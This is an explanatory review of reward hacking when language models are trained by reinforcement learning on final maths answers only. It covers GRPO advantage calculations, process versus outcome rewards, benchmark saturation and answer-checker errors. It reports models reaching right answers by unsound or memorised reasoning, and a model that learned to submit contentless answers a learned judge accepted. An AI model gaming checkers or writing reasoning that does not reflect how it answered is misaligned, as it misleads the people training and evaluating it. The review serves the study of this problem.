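# Reward hacking and benchmark saturation when AI models are trained only on final answers in mathematics

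## What is rewarded when a model is trained on maths answers alone?

A large language model is a program that learns to predict text. Developers then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that get high rewards more likely. When a program can check the results, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and contest mathematics problems are the standard tasks. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then states its answer. It usually receives an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. A process reward instead depends on the quality of the written reasoning, judged step by step or as a whole.

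Language models' scores on mathematics tests have risen sharply. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) found no language model that could answer more than 6.9% of its contest problems. Four years later, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the model of that name, built by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 97.3% on 500 problems from the same collection. These scores measure how often the final answers are right, not whether each step of the reasoning follows and the whole establishes the answer.

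### The contests and the test sets

Many of the problems come from school contests run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA). Its *American Mathematics Competitions* page describes the AMC 10 and AMC 12 as 25 multiple-choice questions in 75 minutes. The MAA invites at least the top 5% on the AMC 12, and the top 2.5% on the AMC 10, to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). According to the MAA, the AIME has 15 much harder questions to answer in three hours, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. The best of those students go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad or its junior version, where they have nine hours over two days to write proofs for six questions.

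AI researchers have turned these exam papers into test sets. An AIME set normally holds the 30 problems from one year's two papers, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points. Sets labelled "AMC" vary more in size. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used 40 problems from the 2023 AMC 12 papers, while *Figure It Out* (2025) used a set of 83. Models can also guess the answers to multiple-choice questions, and some researchers rewrite the questions. *SBSC* (2025) removed the answer options and adapted the problems to have whole-number answers. For example, one problem about drawing balls from an urn has the answer 1/5. The adapted version asks for m + n, where m/n is that fraction in lowest terms, so the reference answer becomes 6.

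Hendrycks and colleagues built MATH, a collection of 12,500 problems from the AMC, the AIME and other contests, each with a worked solution. MATH-500 comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023). They wanted more training problems, so they moved 4,500 of MATH's 5,000 test problems into their training data and tested on the remaining 500, chosen at random. He, Luo and colleagues (2024) gathered harder problems in *OlympiadBench*, which has 8,476 mathematics and physics problems from olympiads, Chinese contests and practice papers for the Chinese college entrance examination.

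*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a short MATH-500 problem as an example: find how many whole numbers n greater than 1 make 2^24 a perfect nth power. If 2^24 = a^n, then a must be a power of 2, and n must divide 24. The divisors of 24 above 1 are 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12 and 24, so the answer is 7.

A program can grade a final answer without checking the reasoning behind it. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the MATH dataset to make this easy. Each final answer is in a marked box, and formatting rules specify details such as how to write a fraction, so comparing two strings is nearly enough. Other answer checkers, the programs or models that decide whether an answer matches the reference, also do some algebra. The checker in *Step-KTO* (2025) finds the final answer by pattern matching, then uses SymPy, a computer algebra library, to test whether it equals the reference.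 Another, by He and colleagues, subtracts one expression from the other and tests whether the difference is zero, allowing an error of 10^-8 for plain numbers.

Proofs can't be graded with this shortcut. He et al. left their 1,748 proof problems out of the automatic scoring because they knew of no accurate way to grade them. *USA* (2026), a paper on a training method of that name, tests on 33 problems from the Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, a set from which proof and construction problems were removed for a similar reason. DeepSeek also excluded proofs from its training data. Training and testing are therefore both restricted to problems with short final answers.

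### One training step

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, the forerunner of DeepSeek-R1, is the plainest example. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning the model as it is before reinforcement learning. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions, 512 in all, and the training adjusted the model according to the rewards they earned. For a mathematics question, a program extracted the final answer from each solution and compared it with the reference answer. A match earned 1 and anything else earned 0. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between two markers, but it did not depend on the content of that reasoning. DeepSeek wanted the reward to work "without imposing constraints on the reasoning process itself".

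The ones and zeros become changes to the model through an algorithm, here group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO scores each solution against the others for the same problem. If the rewards in a group are r₁, r₂, …, the "advantage" of solution i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Take the 2^24 problem and suppose that the model writes eight solutions, two of which end in 7. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. The standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each right answer gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. Now suppose that three of the eight solutions look like this:

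| Written reasoning | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| n must divide 24, which gives 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24 | 7 | 1 | +1.73 |
| n must be even or equal to 24, which gives 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 24 | 7 | 1 | +1.73 |
| n must divide 24, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 12, 24 | 8 | 0 | −0.58 |

The middle solution includes 10, which does not divide 24, and leaves out 3, which does. The errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer and earns the same advantage, +1.73, as the correct argument. The last solution has the right idea and forgets only that n must exceed 1, but it receives a negative advantage.

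GRPO with an outcome reward then assigns a solution's advantage to each of its tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The update raises the probability of tokens in solutions with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest, while other terms in the formula keep the model from changing too much at once. In the middle solution, the stray 10 gets the same advantage as the correct entries around it. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant with a process reward, in which a second model scores each step and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from that token to the end of the solution. That variant could distinguish the first two solutions if the second model gave the step with the error a lower score.

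The size of the push depends on how hard the model currently finds the problem. If a fraction p of the group is right, each right answer has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p). In a group of eight, a single right answer gets +2.65, while seven right answers get +0.38 each. When all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group doesn't push the model in any direction. A lucky answer to a hard problem therefore gets an unusually strong push, because few other solutions succeed.

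Researchers mostly score models on tests the same way, by checking only the final answer. A common measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions has the right final answer, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time and its attempts are independent, its pass@8 on that problem is 1 − 0.75^8, or about 90%. Wu and colleagues treat an untrained model's pass@16 as a plausible ceiling on what it could already do. The nonsensical solution above would count as correct in all of these measures.

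### How the field came to choose this reward

A little over two years before DeepSeek-R1, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind had measured this weakness in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems in two main ways. One version learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which is a form of process feedback. The other was given five worked examples and then trained on its own solutions, but only those with the right final answer. The two versions had similar final-answer error rates, 22.3% for the one trained on human solutions and 23.5% for the answer-only one.

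The two models differed in how often their reasoning was wrong. Human raters checked solutions with the right final answer and found at least one mistaken step in 11.4% of the imitator's solutions and 19.8% of the answer-only version's. The raters often disagreed, so the exact gap is unreliable. The second figure ranges from 7.9% if both raters had to mark a mistake to 31.7% if only one did. The gap persisted when the researchers used a reward model, a second network that scores solutions, to pick the best of 96 attempts. The rates were then 4.4% for the imitator and 12.4% for the answer-only version. The researchers' example of a bad solution concerns a man who uses six face masks a day. To find how many he uses in two days, the model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2 and got the correct answer, 12.

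More encouragingly for outcome feedback, Uesato and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right made predictions that matched human judgements of the steps more often (85%) than its own training labels (77%). When they trained the answer-only version against this reward model instead of the answer check alone, reasoning errors fell from 12.4% to 5.5%. They suspected that recognising a good step was easier for the network than working out the answer, and warned that this might be true only in mathematics, where a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer.

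Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared process and outcome feedback on the harder MATH problems. They paid people to label steps in model-written solutions, which produced about 800,000 usable labels. They trained one reward model on these labels and another on final answers, then had each choose the best from a large pool of solutions. The process-trained model's choices were right on 78.2% of the test problems. It beat both the outcome-trained model and a simple majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. The training data for the two models differed, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller models on identical data, and process feedback again did better. They argued that part of the problem with answer checking is that it labels a solution as good when the reasoning is faulty but the answer is right. They thought MATH might exaggerate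 this problem, whereas Uesato and colleagues thought mathematics in general would understate it. Both can be true, because Lightman and colleagues were comparing MATH with domains where lucky answers are rarer, while Uesato and colleagues were comparing mathematics with domains where bad conduct helps to earn a good rating.

Despite this evidence for process rewards, DeepSeek chose to reward final answers, largely for practical reasons. Lightman and colleagues had needed human labellers because they saw no simple way to automate the judging of steps, while checking an answer against a reference takes almost no work. A learned reward model avoids some of that labour, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that such models, whether they score answers or steps, are open to exploitation in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes a great deal of computing. DeepSeek met this problem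 in a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1, when it used a learned model of human preferences to reward general helpfulness. It confined that reward to the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because longer use could lead to reward hacking. DeepSeek also chose answer rewards because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

The OpenAI and DeepSeek findings conflict less than they seem to. Lightman and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning to train the model that wrote the solutions; they used reward models only to choose among finished solutions. A reward model can do that well and still fail when another model spends thousands of training steps adapting to its mistakes. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), makes much the same distinction, although newer ways of rewarding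 the reasoning have complicated it. Training with the simple reward raised R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 77.9%, and to 86.7% when the final answer came from a vote among several attempts.

### Four things that go by the name of reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning high reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In discussions of mathematics training, the phrase covers at least four different things, and the 2^24 problem can illustrate them all.

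- **Fooling the checker.** The model writes something that is not a correct answer and the program accepts it. It might put 5, 6, 7 and 8 in the box, for a careless checker that only tests whether a 7 is present.
- **Recalling a leaked answer.** The model has met the problem in its training data and reproduces the 7. Wu and colleagues gave the model Qwen2.5-7B only the opening of this very question; it completed the wording exactly and went on to answer 7.
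- **Reaching a right answer by unsound steps.** The list with 10 in it and 3 missing is a case, and so is the man with the face masks.
- **Writing reasoning that the answer does not depend on.** The page may show a flawless count of divisors while the network arrived at 7 in some other way. Uesato and colleagues caution that written steps need not represent the model's internal reasoning, most of which happens in the activations of the network.

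*DeepSeek-R1* uses "reward hacking" in a narrow sense, to mean that the model finds a shortcut that exploits a fault in whatever assigns the reward. Only fooling the checker fits this definition. With a leaked answer, unsound steps or reasoning written for show, the checker still applies its rule correctly, giving a reward of 1 when the right answer is 7 and the model answers 7.

Some authors still use the term "reward hacking" when a model reaches correct answers without sound reasoning, because they consider the purpose of the reward rule. Developers already have the answers to the training problems. They use correct answers as a stand-in for an ability to reason that should carry over to problems without a reference answer, and a model that collects the reward without that ability defeats the purpose of the training. Lightman and colleagues come close to this view when they describe reaching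 correct answers by incorrect reasoning as "misaligned behavior", and they warn that rewarding outcomes as an imperfect stand-in could, at worst, teach models to exploit the reward.

These problems need different remedies. A stricter checker would reject the box with four numbers but would not fix the other three problems. New test questions expose recall, but two errors can happen to produce the right answer on a new problem as easily as on an old one. DeepSeek chose a fixed rule over a learned judge to defend against reward hacking in the narrow sense, but the reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning.

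## Why can rewarding only the answer leave unsound reasoning in place?

An outcome reward does not depend on the reasoning, but it can still favour sound reasoning indirectly, because a sound argument is more likely than a muddled one to reach the right answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) formalised this idea as a theorem about GRPO in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The theorem explains how answer-only training can improve reasoning. But it concerns averages, and unsound solutions that happen to reach the right answer can survive training even when all its assumptions hold.

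### What the theorem proves

For a single problem, let p be the share of the model's solutions whose chain of thought is sound, α the chance that a sound chain ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound chain does. Wen and colleagues' main assumption, which they call logical coherence, is that α is greater than β. They also assume that the group of sampled solutions contains both right and wrong answers and is large enough for its mean and spread to be close to their expected values.

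A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, so the mean reward is

μ = pα + (1 − p)β.

A sound chain earns α on average. GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation σ, so the expected advantage of a sound chain is

(α − μ)/σ = (1 − p)(α − β)/σ,

and that of an unsound chain is

(β − μ)/σ = −p(α − β)/σ.

If α exceeds β, the sound chains' expected advantage is positive and the unsound chains' is negative, which is the theorem.

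Suppose that 30% of the chains are sound (p = 0.3), that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9), and that unsound ones do so 20% of the time (β = 0.2). The mean reward is 0.27 + 0.14 = 0.41. For rewards of 0 and 1 the standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)), here 0.49. The expected advantage is then about +1.00 for a sound chain and −0.43 for an unsound one. Splitting each class by its final answer gives a less comfortable picture:

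| Solution | Share of samples | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, right answer | 27% | +1.20 |
| Sound, wrong answer | 3% | −0.83 |
| Unsound, right answer | 14% | +1.20 |
| Unsound, wrong answer | 56% | −0.83 |

Unsound chains of reasoning have a negative average only because four in five of them fail to reach the correct answer. Those that reach it get +1.20, the same as sound chains that do.

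The theorem's inequalities hold for any feature that goes along with right answers, not only sound reasoning, so GRPO would reinforce any such feature. Wen and colleagues apply the same argument to length. If long chains are right more often than short ones, training should lengthen the chains, which is how they explain the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's solutions during training. They suggest that the same effect may produce needless length on simple problems. Sound reasoning usually predicts a right answer, but recognising a type of contest problem and giving its usual answer might too, and training would then reinforce that as well.

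### How often a guess comes out right

How large β can get depends partly on the form of the answer. Each AMC question has five options, so a blind guess is right one time in five, the same β as in the example above. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so the chance falls to one in a thousand. Guessing therefore yields an average of five right answers on a 25-question AMC paper and 0.015 on a 15-question AIME paper.

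The odds improve with repeated attempts, which matters both in training, where the model writes many solutions to each problem, and for pass@k. If every guess is independent and every possible answer equally likely, the chances are:

| | AMC (five options) | AIME (0 to 999) |
|---|---|---|
| One guess is right | 20% | 0.1% |
| At least one of 16 is right | 97% | 1.6% |
| At least one of 1,024 is right | nearly 100% | 64% |

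DeepSeek used groups of 16 answers to train R1-Zero. In a group that size, blind guesses on a five-option question would nearly always include some correct answers, which would be rewarded. Blind guesses on an AIME question rarely would, but a single correct answer among the 16 would have an advantage of +3.87. Some researchers rewrite AMC problems to have whole-number answers, which removes most of the reward for blind guessing. Logic puzzles that ask whether a statement is true have even fewer possible answers than five-option questions. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which the model correctly rejects a statement about a character called Hattie, but a theorem-proving program cannot verify the steps.

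Models seldom guess blindly, though. A half-finished argument can narrow a thousand candidates to two or three, and β is then far above 0.1%. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) tested how firmly a model's reasoning determined its answer. They took solutions by two 30-billion-parameter models to problems from a public training set, cut off the last tenth of the reasoning, and had the model finish again. Their answer checker was nearly perfect on these problems, but when the original solution was short and correct and the problem was hard, the new endings reached the right answer only 74% of the time on average. Some of the misses may be ordinary slips, but Qian and colleagues take the result as evidence that the original answers were partly guesses. Many solutions with wrong answers also led to right ones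 when the model redid the ending.

They then used this test as the reward, replacing each solution's score of 0 or 1 with the average success of eight new endings. One model, Nemotron-3-Nano, reached 95.4% on the 2026 AIME after this training, compared with 91.5% after ordinary GRPO. The new reward discourages premature guessing, but it measures how reliably the model reaches the correct answer from the reasoning, which is not quite the same as whether the reasoning is sound. If a model has memorised the answer and repeats it every time, all eight endings succeed even if the reasoning is unsound.

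### Where training on a single problem ends up

The theorem gives the direction of an update. To see where the updates lead, it helps to look at the objective that many versions of GRPO pursue, which is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the base model:

average reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π₀(y) is the base model's probability of writing solution y, and π(y) is the trained model's. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart the two are by averaging log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the trained model's solutions. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

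*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) has a short derivation of the best possible π. Require the probabilities to add up to 1, differentiate with respect to π(y), and set the result to zero:

r(y) − λ[log(π(y)/π₀(y)) + 1] + c = 0,

where r(y) is the reward and c is a constant that does not depend on y. Solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

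where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each solution's original probability by exp(reward/λ). With an outcome reward, that factor is the same for every solution with the right answer. If the base model wrote a certain sound solution twice as often as a certain lucky one, the trained model does too.

Applied to the earlier example, with 27% of solutions right and sound and 14% right but unsound, the formula gives:

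| Penalty λ | Right answer | Right and sound | Gap, in points | Unsound chains with the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41% | 27% | 14 | 20% |
| 1 | 65% | 43% | 22 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 55% | 29 | 65% |
| 0.2 | 99% | 65% | 34 | 97% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 66% | 34 | 100% |

As the penalty shrinks, accuracy on the problem rises to 100%, but the share of solutions that are both sound and correct rises only to 0.27/0.41, or 66%. That is more than twice the share before training, so the reasoning has improved in absolute terms. But accuracy has become a worse measure of the reasoning, because it now exceeds the share of sound solutions by 34 points, up from 14 before training.

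This is consistent with the theorem, which predicts the rise in the share of sound chains from 30% to 66%. But Wen and colleagues also expect β to fall during training as accidental successes become rarer, and in this example it climbs from 20% to 100%. It climbs because training removes the unsound chains with wrong answers and leaves those with right answers. Once α and β are both 100%, the reward gives sound chains no advantage.

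*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that the limit is the base model restricted to its right answers, and that this is the closest distribution to the base model among all those that always answer correctly. The penalty that developers include to preserve what the base model knows therefore also preserves its lucky solutions. Dropping the penalty does not solve the problem, because a model that always writes the same lucky solution then gets the same score as one that always reasons soundly.

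Lyu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limit of Outcome Reward for Learning Mathematical Reasoning*, treat this indifference to reasoning as useful. They assume that all solutions with the right answer are equally valid, and prove that imitating sampled solutions with right answers is enough to learn the optimum. In their method, the chance of picking a given one of these solutions to imitate approaches its original probability divided by the model's accuracy. For the sound solutions in this example, that is again 0.27/0.41. The method, which also uses a learned component to weight individual tokens, raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 from 92.8% to 94.0%.

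*FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a constant ratio in actual training. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with an outcome reward and had a larger model look for invalid steps in the solutions with right answers. Accuracy rose steadily, while the flawed share of those solutions stayed at around 30%. The formula would predict this if only the reward and the penalty mattered. But the pattern is not universal, since Wen and colleagues found that the sound share rose during their training run.

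Real networks may not reach the ideal optimum. Dymetman argues that a language model can easily concentrate probability on a few right solutions but struggles to spread it over all of them in the correct proportions. He demonstrates this with a toy model that writes sequences of three symbols and earns the reward if the first and last symbols match. The model chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. With the penalty at 0.1, it wrote "0, 0, 0", which satisfies the rule by repeating one symbol, 97% of the time. The six valid sequences whose middle symbol differs should have made up about 49% of the output but almost never appeared. In a large language model, the solutions that remain could be sound or could be shortcuts, depending on which are easier for the network to produce reliably.

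### What changes when problems share parameters

The argument so far considers one problem in isolation and assumes that training can adjust the probability of each solution separately. In a real network, the same parameters produce the solutions to every problem, so an update on one problem affects the others. This may favour sound methods, because they carry over to other problems.

A model can get the right answer to the 2^24 problem, 7, by counting the divisors of 24 greater than 1, by recalling the answer, or by using the faulty rule that n must be 24 or an even number up to 12. If the exponent is 36, counting divisors gives the right answer, 8. Recall still gives 7, and the faulty rule, which now allows 36 and the even numbers up to 18, gives 10. Over many such problems, the updates that favour counting divisors reinforce one another, while updates strengthen the recalled answer and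 the faulty rule on some problems and weaken them on others.

The effect can be large. Suppose the network could choose only between a sound and an unsound way of working, with the same success rates as before, 90% and 20%, on every problem. It could not single out the lucky solutions, because they differ from problem to problem. The optimum then weights each way of working by its original share times exp(average reward/λ). With λ at 0.1, the sound share rises from 30% to 99.8%, compared with 66% in the single-problem calculation. Accuracy levels off at about 90%, and nearly all of the right answers come from sound work.

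Real training lies between these two extremes. A large network has room to memorise many separate answers, and developers often train on the same problems repeatedly. Shared parameters favour methods that work on many problems, but some of those methods are unsound, such as working out a few small cases and assuming that the pattern continues.

Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, prove that rewarding only the final answer can produce sound reasoning in one setting. Their model receives a starting point and a jumbled list of links that form two chains, and must name the end of the chain containing that starting point. It can follow the links forward one at a time, but it can also earn nearly the full reward by wandering back and forth along the chain until it happens to reach the end. They prove that if the training data include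 enough easy examples with few steps, the model learns the direct method, which also works on longer chains than those in training. With no such examples, the model stays almost unchanged even after a training time that grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems of difficulty 15 gave 52.9% accuracy at that difficulty, while training on a mix of difficulties from 1 to 10 gave 91.6% accuracy at difficulty 15. In a simpler version of the task, another language model judged that 98 of 100 correct solutions followed the expected step-by-step procedure. This is good evidence that an outcome reward can teach a general method. But the proof covers only a one-layer network, and the alternative solution it considers is inefficient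 rather than unsound. Neither the proof nor the experiments tested whether training favours a sound method over a memorised answer.

### When recall works better than reasoning

The theorem's main assumption can also fail when the model has memorised the answer to a hard problem. Suppose that half of its chains are proper attempts, of which only 30% reach the right answer, while the other half recall the answer and are right 80% of the time. With p = 0.5, α = 0.3 and β = 0.8, the mean reward is 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55. The expected advantage is −0.50 for a proper attempt and +0.50 for recall, so training lowers the share of sound chains. On this problem alone, the KL-regularised optimum would reduce that share from 50% to 0.15/0.55, or 27%, while raising accuracy from 55% to 100%.

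The example depends on what counts as sound. If a sound chain must fully establish the answer, it can be marked wrong only if it misstates its own conclusion or the answer checker makes a mistake. α is then close to 1 and nearly always exceeds β. For α to be as low as 0.3, the sound class must include properly reasoned attempts that fail because of a late calculation error or a lack of space. The strict definition counts those attempts as unsound, which makes the theorem's assumption safer but less informative, because the reward still pushes the model away from properly reasoned attempts that fail and towards recall that succeeds.

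Wen and colleagues concede that the assumption may not always hold. A base model can have mistaken biases from its original training that happen to produce right answers, and answer-only training may then reinforce them. They suggest that human feedback or guidance from another model's solutions may then be necessary. They also note that their theorem covers the problems in the training set and does not guarantee better reasoning on new ones. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) describes a form this failure might take, in which the model retrieves or guesses the answer and then writes a plausible justification that played no part in finding it.

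### When every sampled answer is right

As a model improves, its training problems become saturated, meaning that nearly every attempt ends in the right answer. When every answer in a group is right, every advantage is zero, so the reward has no effect on the sound solutions or the unsound ones. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, give the probability that this happens. If the model's accuracy on a problem is a and the group has G solutions, the chance that all of them earn the same reward is

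a^G + (1 − a)^G.

In a group of 16 solutions, the chance that all of them reach the correct answer is 44% at an accuracy of 95% and 85% at 99%. When that happens, they all get the same reward, so the group contains no information about which solutions to prefer. In the worked example, about a third of the solutions are still unsound when accuracy reaches 99%, and from then on most groups are uninformative in this way. The KL penalty still acts, but it only pulls the model back towards the base model, which produced the unsound solutions with correct answers in the first place.

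Agrawal and colleagues regard groups with all answers right as mostly harmless. They are more concerned with hard problems, where every attempt fails and the model also learns nothing. Their method uses a model to score individual steps, but only when all the answers in a group are wrong. It deliberately skips groups with all answers right, on the grounds that the model has already solved those problems. That is reasonable if the aim is accuracy, but it leaves any unsound solutions in those groups uncorrected.

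Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, looked for a way to keep training a model on problems it already solves almost every time. They sampled 128 solutions to each of the 7,500 MATH training problems from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model got all 128 right on 2,455 problems and between 121 and 127 right on another 2,147, so about 61% of the set was saturated. For each problem in the second group, they took one of the rare wrong solutions, cut it off at a point from which the model recovered about half the time, and trained the model to continue from there. The model's attempts at each problem then included both right and wrong answers, which restored the training signal.

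The model's average accuracy on five contest test sets rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary training on the same problems reached only 40.7%, and training on an equal number of new problems of medium difficulty reached 44.0%. The model also got better at recovering from a bad start. When Kim and colleagues gave it the first 30% of a wrong solution, its accuracy fell by 6.5 points, compared with 12.0 for the original model. But it gained only 12.1 points from a correct start, compared with 20.0 for the original model.

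The reward in this method still depends only on the final answer. The method recovers information from rare wrong answers, so it could recover none from the 2,455 problems that the model always got right. Any unsound solutions to those problems had already earned full reward, and the method did not directly discourage them.

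## Can a model earn the reward by exploiting the answer checker?

The calculations so far assume that the answer checker never makes a mistake. Real checkers sometimes withhold the reward from a right answer (a false rejection) or give it to a wrong one (a false acceptance). A model can exploit only false acceptances, and how common they are depends on how the checker works and what sort of answer it has to compare.

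### How checkers compare answers

Rule-based checkers extract the final answer and compare it with the reference, either as a string or as a mathematical expression. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports that the extraction method alone can shift a model's MATH score by up to 10 points. Other checkers have a second language model judge whether the two answers match. Developers can also combine the two approaches by consulting the second model only when the rules reject an answer.

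*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples of a rule-based checker rejecting a correct answer. In a trigonometry problem, the reference answer was π/4, and the checker rejected 45°, which is the same angle. In a counting problem, the reference answer was the binomial coefficient C(n, 4), and the checker rejected its expanded form, n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, found that one checker accepts 10,001 when the reference answer is 10,000, because it tolerates an error of one part in 10,000. The other three rule-based checkers in the audit rejected every answer that was off by one. Xin also rewrote reference answers without changing their meaning, and the four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these versions. For one widely used checker, spacing and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93%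 of the failures. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the figures are not error rates for actual training.

### What each error does to training

Suppose that two of eight solutions have the right answer and the checker rejects one of them. Under GRPO, the accepted solution gets an advantage of +2.65, while the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones. If the checker rejects both, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. If it instead accepts both right answers and one wrong one, all three get +1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones.

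*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses the average effect of checker errors. Let t be the chance that the checker accepts a right answer and f the chance that it accepts a wrong one. If t exceeds f, accuracy rises, though more slowly than with a perfect checker. If t equals f, the reward carries no information about correctness, and if f exceeds t, accuracy falls. The algebra is the same as in Wen and colleagues' theorem, with right and wrong answers in place of sound and unsound chains.

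Gupta and Joshi cite measurements of both rates on MATH-500. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, so t − f was 0.90. A language model acting as judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so t − f was 0.50. Either should be good enough for learning if the errors are random. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were flipped, and some Qwen models have improved even with purely random rewards, so results from that family need some caution.

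The formula no longer holds when errors depend on something the model controls. The model can then learn to write the kind of answer that the checker wrongly accepts, which it can't do when errors are random. The false-acceptance rate may start near zero and climb as the model produces more such answers. Gupta and Joshi describe a controlled arithmetic experiment in which the checker accepted any response with one particular feature. The model ended training with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

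### How common false rejections are

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured false rejections on a collection of more than 250,000 problems. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote four solutions to each, and a rule-based checker rejected about 226,000 of the answers that were in the required format. Two other language models regraded the rejected answers, and Xu and colleagues counted as correct the 87,000, or 38.5%, that both accepted. A manual check of 200 of them found one mistake. Because the 38.5% is a share of rejected answers only, the checker's error rate on all correct answers was lower. The most common causes of false rejection were words in the answer, formatting, and differences of notation, such as an interval where the reference had an inequality.

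During training on 5,000 hard problems, the checker falsely rejected an average of about 20% of the solutions at each step. Early on, it rejected every answer for 50% of the problems, but only 35% had no right answer after the regrading. So for about 15% of the problems, the model had found the right answer at least once and learned nothing from it.

TinyV itself is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers that the rules reject, at an extra cost of about 6%. Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without it:

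| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| OlympiadBench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the gain is on HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from problems whose answers are hard to check. Without it, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first model and 1.6 for the second. They also chose training problems on which false rejections occurred, so the benefit would probably be smaller on an ordinary training set.

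### Judges that a model learns to fool

Huang and colleagues tested three rule-based checkers on solutions from a strong model. About 99% or more of the answers the checkers accepted were right. The checker that mainly compares strings accepted 86% of the right answers on average, and the two that parse mathematical expressions accepted 92% to 93%. The checkers rejected more right answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers.

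Adding a second model to check answers helped at first. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B using only rules to check its answers, and it averaged 55.0% on six test sets. The average rose to 57.3% when a general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter model rechecked the answers that the rules rejected. They then trained this second model specifically for checking. Among answers the rules had rejected, it accepted 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct.

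But with this more accurate judge, the best average was only 55.6%. After about 450 training steps the reward rose sharply, while GPT-4o, Huang and colleagues' independent grader, marked fewer answers correct. The model had learned to submit answers that had no mathematical content but that the judge accepted. Its test accuracy then collapsed. This is reward hacking in the narrow sense, and the judge's better score on a fixed set of answers did not predict it.

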